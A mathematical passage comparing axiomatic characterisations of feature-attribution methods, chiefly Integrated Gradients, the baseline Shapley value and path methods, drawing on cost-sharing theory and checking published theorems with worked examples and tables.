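Lundstrom and colleagues' counterexample has a single feature, and its attribution is $f(x') - f(x)$, the change in output with the wrong sign. This rule satisfies both axioms but gives a negative attribution whenever the output rises. Requiring completeness would exclude it, but not the stretched loop, which is complete, linear and affine scale invariant and satisfies dummy, yet gave 2 and −1 for $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that the reduction works if non-decreasing positivity is added as an axiom.

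The flaw probably does less damage to Sundararajan and Najmi's conclusions. For the baseline Shapley value, they assume demand monotonicity, which provides much of the missing positivity. If a feature gets zero when it hasn't changed, raising it from its baseline cannot give it a negative attribution in a function that never falls. For IG, they assume proportionality, which the earlier calculation of the shares of $x_1^2x_2$ used without positivity. Similar identities exist for every polynomial, but positivity is still needed to extend the result from polynomials to other smooth functions.

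### What the axioms allow without positivity

Lundstrom and colleagues left open which methods satisfy the original axioms without positivity. They conjectured that the methods satisfying completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance are exactly the mixtures of general path methods, including paths that loop or double back, as long as there is an upper limit on path length.

They show why some limit is necessary. For $x_1x_2$ on the unit square, a path that circles the square $n$ times clockwise (anticlockwise if $n$ is negative) and then follows the diagonal gives $0.5 + n$ to $x_1$ and $0.5 - n$ to $x_2$. Suppose a mixture gives weight 1/2 to the path with $n = -2$, 1/4 to $n = 4$, 1/8 to $n = -8$, and so on. The circles then contribute $-1 + 1 - 1 + \dots$ to $x_1$, which does not converge. If all the circles are clockwise, the attributions are plus and minus infinity, and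 completeness fails.

No proof or refutation of the conjecture seems to have appeared since 2022. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues from 2026 doesn't settle it, because it takes the path as given. For smooth models, however, a simple rule shows that the conjecture is false. Let $m$ be the mixed derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1 \partial x_2$ at the input, and define

$$A_1 = \mathrm{IG}_1 + m, \qquad A_2 = \mathrm{IG}_2 - m$$

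Every other feature keeps its IG attribution. The two changes cancel, so the rule is complete. It is linear because differentiation is linear. If the model is constant in $x_1$ or $x_2$, then $m$ is zero, so the rule satisfies dummy. It is implementation-invariant because $m$ depends only on the function.

No mixture of paths with a limit on their length can reproduce this rule. On a path of length $L$ or less, the credit to $x_1$ is at most $L$ times the steepest slope in $x_1$. Take

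$$f = x_1 \tanh\bigl(k(x_2 - 1)\bigr)$$

where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1. The slope in $x_1$ is never larger than 1 in size, so these mixtures give $x_1$ at most $L$. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, however, $m$ equals $k$, and $A_1$ is at least $k - 1$. We can choose $k$ as large as we like.

Very small loops show why the conjecture fails for this rule. Going once around a square of side $\varepsilon$ near the input moves about $\varepsilon^2 m$ of credit between the two features. Moving the full amount $m$ therefore takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, which have a total length of about $4/\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the result approaches the rule, but the length grows without limit.

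The formula needs a second derivative at the input, which a ReLU network may not have, so the formula alone does not settle the question for networks with kinks. Non-decreasing positivity excludes the rule because the rule gives $x_1x_2$ the attributions 3/2 and −1/2 at $(1,1)$.

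## Whether the axioms leave only the straight line

Completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity allow every mixture of monotone path methods. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues argued for choosing IG among them because the straight line is the simplest path and because IG is the only path method that satisfies symmetry. The symmetry claim is false as stated. In 2023, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn published four theorems that single out IG under stronger assumptions.

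### What symmetry requires

Symmetry requires two features to get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have the same baseline value and the same actual value. To show that this forces the straight line, Sundararajan and colleagues take a path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ that leaves the diagonal, and look for a symmetric function on which it gives unequal attributions.

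The function $x_1x_2$ does not rule out every path that leaves the diagonal. Its attribution to $x_1$ is the area under the path and its attribution to $x_2$ is the area above it, so an S-shaped path can still give 1/2 to each. The proof therefore needs a symmetric function that changes only on one stretch of the path, between two successive points $(a,a)$ and $(b,b)$ where the path meets the diagonal.

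Lerma and Lucas noticed that the function in the 2017 proof has two conflicting values at some points, for example where one feature is below $a$ and the other above $b$. They replaced it with a product $g(x_1)\,g(x_2)$, where $g$ is 0 up to $a$, rises with slope 1 until $b$, and is constant after that. The parts of a monotone path before $(a,a)$ and after $(b,b)$ then contribute nothing to the attributions. Between these points, the two features' attributions are the areas below and above the path in the square with corners $(a,a)$ and $(b,b)$. The path stays on one side of the diagonal there, so the areas differ and symmetry fails.

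This proves that two features with equal baselines and equal values must move together along the path. But most features don't match in this way, and symmetry doesn't constrain the path for those that don't. The 2017 proof covers only the baseline $(0, \dots, 0)$ and the input $(1, \dots, 1)$, where all the features match.

### Bent paths that satisfy symmetry

Lerma and Lucas's counterexample has two features. Between a baseline $p$ and an input $q$, it holds both features back from the straight line by $t(1-t)D$ at time $t$, where $D = (p_1-p_2)^2 + (q_1-q_2)^2$. If the features match, $D$ is zero and the path is straight. Otherwise it generally bends. (They describe these paths as monotone, but that is true only if $D$ is small enough. From $(0,0)$ to $(3,1)$, $D$ is 4 and both features start by moving backwards.)

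Lundstrom and Razaviyayn avoid this problem with a path on which feature $i$ has covered a fraction $t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}$ of its way at time $t$. Features that change by the same amount move together, and the others don't. For $x_1x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1, 1/2)$, the path is $x_1 = t$ and $x_2 = t^{1/4}/2$, so

$$A_1 = \int_0^1 \tfrac{1}{2}\, t^{1/4}\, dt = 0.4, \qquad A_2 = 0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$$

IG gives 0.25 to each.

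Lerma and Lucas call their own path artificial and see no reason to use it. The serial method in cost sharing uses a more natural path, which raises all demands at the same speed, stopping each one at its final level. *Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing* (Koster, 1998) describes how Friedman and Moulin extended the method from one good to several.

Matching features always move together on the serial path, so the method satisfies symmetry. In the example, the path goes from $(0,0)$ to $(1/2, 1/2)$ and then to $(1, 1/2)$. Each feature gets 1/8 on the first segment, and $x_1$ gets another 1/4 on the second.

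| Path | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Lerma and Lucas | 0.229 | 0.271 |
| Lundstrom and Razaviyayn | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| Serial method | 0.375 | 0.125 |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger symmetry axiom. If two features are interchangeable in the function, and we swap their values in both the baseline and the input, their attributions must swap too. This axiom does not single out the straight line, because all three bent paths in the table follow the same rule for every feature and therefore satisfy it.

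### Four theorems

Economists had already characterised the Aumann–Shapley method in many ways. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list nine papers from 1982 to 2014 and adapt two of the ideas, proportionality and symmetric monotonicity, to neural networks. Their other two theorems start from symmetry and from the treatment of monomials.

| Assumption | Symmetry | Proportionality | Symmetric monotonicity | Monomials |
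|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single monotone path | yes | – | – | – |
| Linearity | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Completeness | – | yes | yes | – |
| Dummy | – | – | yes | – |
| Non-decreasing positivity | – | yes | only for kinks | – |
| Affine scale invariance | yes | yes | – | – |
| Models covered | smooth or with kinks | smooth or with kinks | smooth or with kinks | smooth |

The symmetry theorem doesn't need linearity, completeness, dummy or positivity as separate assumptions, because every monotone path method has these properties. The theorems apply only where IG exists, so they don't cover a line that runs along a kink in the network.

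### Symmetry with a single path

In the first theorem, affine scale invariance does the work that symmetry could not. Changing units and zero points turns any baseline into $(0, \dots, 0)$ and any input into $(1, \dots, 1)$, provided every feature changes. If such changes leave the attributions alone, the path between any two points must be a stretched copy of a single path between those corners. All the features match there, so symmetry forces that path onto the diagonal. (The printed proof leaves out the speeds at which the features move, but the argument about areas fills the gap.)

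The bent paths fail affine scale invariance. In the example for the serial method, suppose we record $x_2$ in units half as large. The input becomes $(1,1)$ and the model becomes $x_1x_2/2$, which gives the same output. The serial path is now the diagonal, and the attributions change from 0.375 and 0.125 to 0.25 each.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption of a single path. The baseline Shapley value satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance, along with the four axioms that characterise mixtures of monotone paths. So does any fixed weighted average of the Shapley value and IG. Equal weights, for example, divide $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$ into 7/12 and 5/12. The grid method that divides each feature into $m$ steps also satisfies all these axioms, for every $m$. The axioms therefore leave infinitely many methods between the Shapley value and IG.

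Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that averages over several paths also satisfy their axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify using only one path on the grounds that it saves computation. That is a good practical reason to use IG on a large network, but it doesn't show that IG divides the credit better than an average over several paths.

### Two functions that determine the path

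The other three theorems don't assume a single path. Each requires $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$, with a baseline of zero, to be divided into 2/3 for $x_1$ and 1/3 for $x_2$, and $x_1x_2^2$ to be divided the other way round. For a mixture of monotone path methods, these two requirements are enough to force the straight line.

To see why, take a mixture of paths from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ and measure how far they stray from the diagonal. At any point, $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ is zero on the diagonal and positive elsewhere. We can integrate it along each path as $x_2$ goes from 0 to 1, and average over the paths:

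$$\text{average of} \int (x_1 - x_2)^2\, dx_2 = A_2(x_1^2x_2) - A_2(x_1x_2^2) + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Here $A_2$ is the mixture's attribution for $x_2$. The equation follows from expanding the square to $x_1^2 - 2x_1x_2 + x_2^2$. The first term, $x_1^2$, is the slope of $x_1^2x_2$ in $x_2$, so its integral is $x_2$'s credit for that function. Likewise, $2x_1x_2$ is the slope of $x_1x_2^2$ in $x_2$. The integral of $x_2^2$ from 0 to 1 is 1/3 on every path.

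With IG's attributions, the right side is $1/3 - 2/3 + 1/3 = 0$. A square can average zero only if it is zero almost everywhere, so every path with any weight in the mixture must follow the diagonal. With the Shapley value, the right side is $1/2 - 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/3$, which is positive because the paths follow the edges instead of the diagonal. With more features, we can repeat the calculation for each pair.

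The choice between IG and every other mixture therefore depends on whether there is a good reason to divide $x_1^2x_2$ in the ratio 2 to 1. The three theorems give different reasons for this ratio.

### Proportionality

The second theorem repairs Sundararajan and Najmi's argument from proportionality by adding non-decreasing positivity. Proportionality applies when a model depends only on the sum of its features, but the earlier calculation with cubes showed that it also determines the shares of $x_1^2x_2$.

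Together with affine scale invariance, the proportionality axiom also covers weighted sums of the inputs, which are much more common in machine learning than plain sums. In the earlier logistic regression, income added twice as much to the log-odds as low debts did, so proportionality requires that income get twice as much credit, as it does under IG.

It also applies to single units in a network. For the earlier unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, it requires IG's split of 2/3 and 1/3. Linearity then gives the IG attributions for any network with one hidden layer, unless the contributions to some unit cancel exactly, because completeness then doesn't determine the scale of that unit's attributions.

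This theorem doesn't list dummy as an axiom because it follows from the others. As a feature's weight in the sum shrinks to zero, its proportional share does too, and positivity prevents the share from jumping to another value when the weight reaches zero.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn illustrate the proportionality axiom with investors whose return depends only on the total they invest. One investor's dollar has the same effect as another's, so paying the same return on each dollar seems fair. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. Pixels are rarely interchangeable in this way, because an image network usually responds to the pattern and not to the total brightness.

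A defender of the Shapley value can also reject the axiom where it does apply. The ReLU unit above activates only with both features, so on this view they deserve equal credit, however much each contributes to the sum.

A better argument for proportionality is based on splitting features. Suppose a model depends only on $x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$. If we record $x_1$ as two features with the value 1 each, the model has three interchangeable features, and by symmetry each gets a third of the credit. If splitting a feature must not change its total attribution, then $x_1$ must have had 2/3 of the credit before the split. The same reasoning works for any values in a whole-number ratio.

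Sprumont's theorem about splitting and merging uses a similar idea in cost sharing. *On the discrete version of the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method* also gives a variant with an axiom called No Reshuffling, which requires that if customers consume perfect substitutes, the total they pay depends only on their total consumption. Proportionality is therefore most plausible where the division into features is arbitrary. For example, the division of a patch of sky into pixels is arbitrary if the network depends only on the patch's average brightness.

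### Symmetric monotonicity

The third theorem adapts an axiom that Peyton Young introduced for cost sharing in 1985. Suppose that one model's slope in feature $i$ is at most another model's slope in feature $j$ at every point in the box. Then feature $i$'s attribution in the first model, divided by the change in feature $i$, must be at most feature $j$'s attribution in the second, divided by the change in feature $j$. The axiom also requires that an unchanged feature get zero attribution.

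For $x_1^2x_2$, the slope in $x_2$ is $x_1^2$, which is also the slope of the model $x_1^3/3$ in $x_1$. Both features go from 0 to 1, so $x_2$ must get the same attribution in the first model as $x_1$ gets in the second. The second model depends only on $x_1$, so $x_1$ must get the full rise in the model's output, 1/3. In the first model, $x_2$ must therefore also get 1/3, which leaves 2/3 for $x_1$.

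Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend this to all monomials by moving powers from one feature to another, one at a time, between models with equal slopes. For other smooth models, they approximate the slope in each feature by polynomials that lie just above and just below it. Positivity follows here from comparing the model with one whose output is always zero, so they don't need to assume it separately. For networks with kinks, they either assume positivity or restate the axiom to compare changes over short steps instead of slopes.

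The axiom excludes the other methods because it compares different features. If it compared only the same feature in two models, every mixture of monotone path methods would satisfy it. These methods multiply a feature's change by a weighted average of its slopes, so steeper slopes can't produce a smaller attribution per unit. But the Shapley value can fail the comparison between features, because it averages the slope in $x_1$ over the horizontal edges of the box and the slope in $x_2$ over the vertical ones. IG averages all the slopes over the same points with the same weights, so features with equal slopes always get equal attributions per unit.

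Someone who prefers the Shapley value has a reason to treat the two models differently. In $x_1^3/3$, feature 1 raises the output by itself. In $x_1^2x_2$, feature 2 has the same slope at every point as feature 1 does in the first model, but it has no effect when feature 1 is zero. The Shapley value gives feature 2 1/2 instead of 1/3 because it splits a joint effect equally among the features needed to produce it. Symmetric monotonicity rules this out because it lets a feature's attribution depend only on that feature's own slopes.

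The units also make the axiom hard to judge. It can require comparing credit per year of age in one model with credit per dollar of income in another. IG satisfies the axiom whatever the units, but it's unclear why an explanation should have to satisfy it.

### Splitting monomials by their exponents

The fourth theorem assumes the result for monomials, requiring each product of powers of the changes $x_i - x'_i$ to be divided among the inputs in proportion to the exponents. A continuity axiom then covers other analytic functions. Under this axiom, the attributions of a function's Taylor polynomials around the baseline must approach those of the function as the polynomials' degree increases. The argument also needs linearity to add up the terms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn include linearity in their summary table but leave it out of the theorem's statement.

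These assumptions come close to stating the conclusion, because a rule for every monomial is also a rule for every polynomial. We could characterise the Shapley value in the same way by dividing each monomial equally among the features it contains. The theorem helps show where the two methods differ, but the choice between them depends on which division of a monomial seems fair. As the example of $x_1^{100}x_2$ showed, the exponents can depend on the scale used to record a feature.

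The continuity axiom also needs a restriction. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state that the Taylor polynomials of an analytic function converge to it over the whole domain, but this is false for many ordinary models. The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, is analytic everywhere, yet its Taylor series around 0 converges only for inputs within a distance of $\pi$. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 5, the correct attribution is 0.49, since the output rises from 0.5 to 0.993. The polynomials give very different values:

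| Degree of the polynomial | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG attribution | 1.25 | −1.35 | 5.16 | −11.31 |

The attributions diverge as the degree increases, so IG itself violates the axiom for this function. The theorem does hold for functions whose Taylor series converges throughout the domain. To extend it further, we could require the attributions to be analytic in the input, so that their values near the baseline determine their values everywhere else.

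### What each method gives up

Friedman and Moulin proved that an additive method that satisfies dummy can have at most two of four properties economists have asked for: scale invariance, demand monotonicity, proportionality and the upper bound on what each good can be charged.

IG and the Shapley value both fail the upper bound, which protects small customers. The serial method satisfies it.

Moulin and Sprumont (2003), in *On Demand Responsiveness in Additive Cost Sharing*, add a further requirement called group monotonicity. If several customers increase their demands, they must not all pay less. IG's formula fails this even for a single customer, who can pay less by demanding more. The Shapley–Shubik method never lets one customer do this, but it can let every member of a group pay less when they all demand more.

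An example shows how that can happen in a model. Suppose a lender gives an applicant a score of 1 if three ratings add up to at least 2, and 0 otherwise, with a baseline of zero. The baseline Shapley values are:

| Ratings | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1.5, 1 and 0.5 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At first, only the first two ratings together reach 2, and the third makes no difference. Once both have risen to 1.5, any two of the three ratings are enough. The first two features therefore both lose credit when they rise together, although the score is still 1. Each gains credit from its own rise but loses more from the other's. Demand monotonicity therefore supports the Shapley value as a way to keep users from misreading a change in one feature, but not a change in several.

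The serial method satisfies group monotonicity, and Sprumont (2010), in *An Axiomatization of the Serial Cost-Sharing Method*, makes this property the key axiom for deriving it. The comparison between the three methods is then:

| Property | IG | Baseline Shapley value | Serial method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale invariance | yes | yes | no |
| Proportionality | yes | no | no |
| Demand monotonicity | no | yes | yes |
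| Upper bound for small demands | no | no | yes |
| Group monotonicity | no | no | yes |

The serial method satisfies the most properties in this table, but it's the least suitable for most models because its attributions depend on the units of the features. This matters less when the features share a unit, as several sums of money do.

The Moulin–Shenker rule, which Koster studies, keeps both the serial idea and scale invariance by giving up linearity. Each demand rises at a speed inversely proportional to its current marginal cost, so charges grow at the same rate for every customer whose demand is not yet fully met. Changing the units of a good changes its speed and its marginal cost in ways that cancel. The rule is also demand monotonic, but it isn't linear, because its path depends on the cost function, as Guided IG's path depends on the model.
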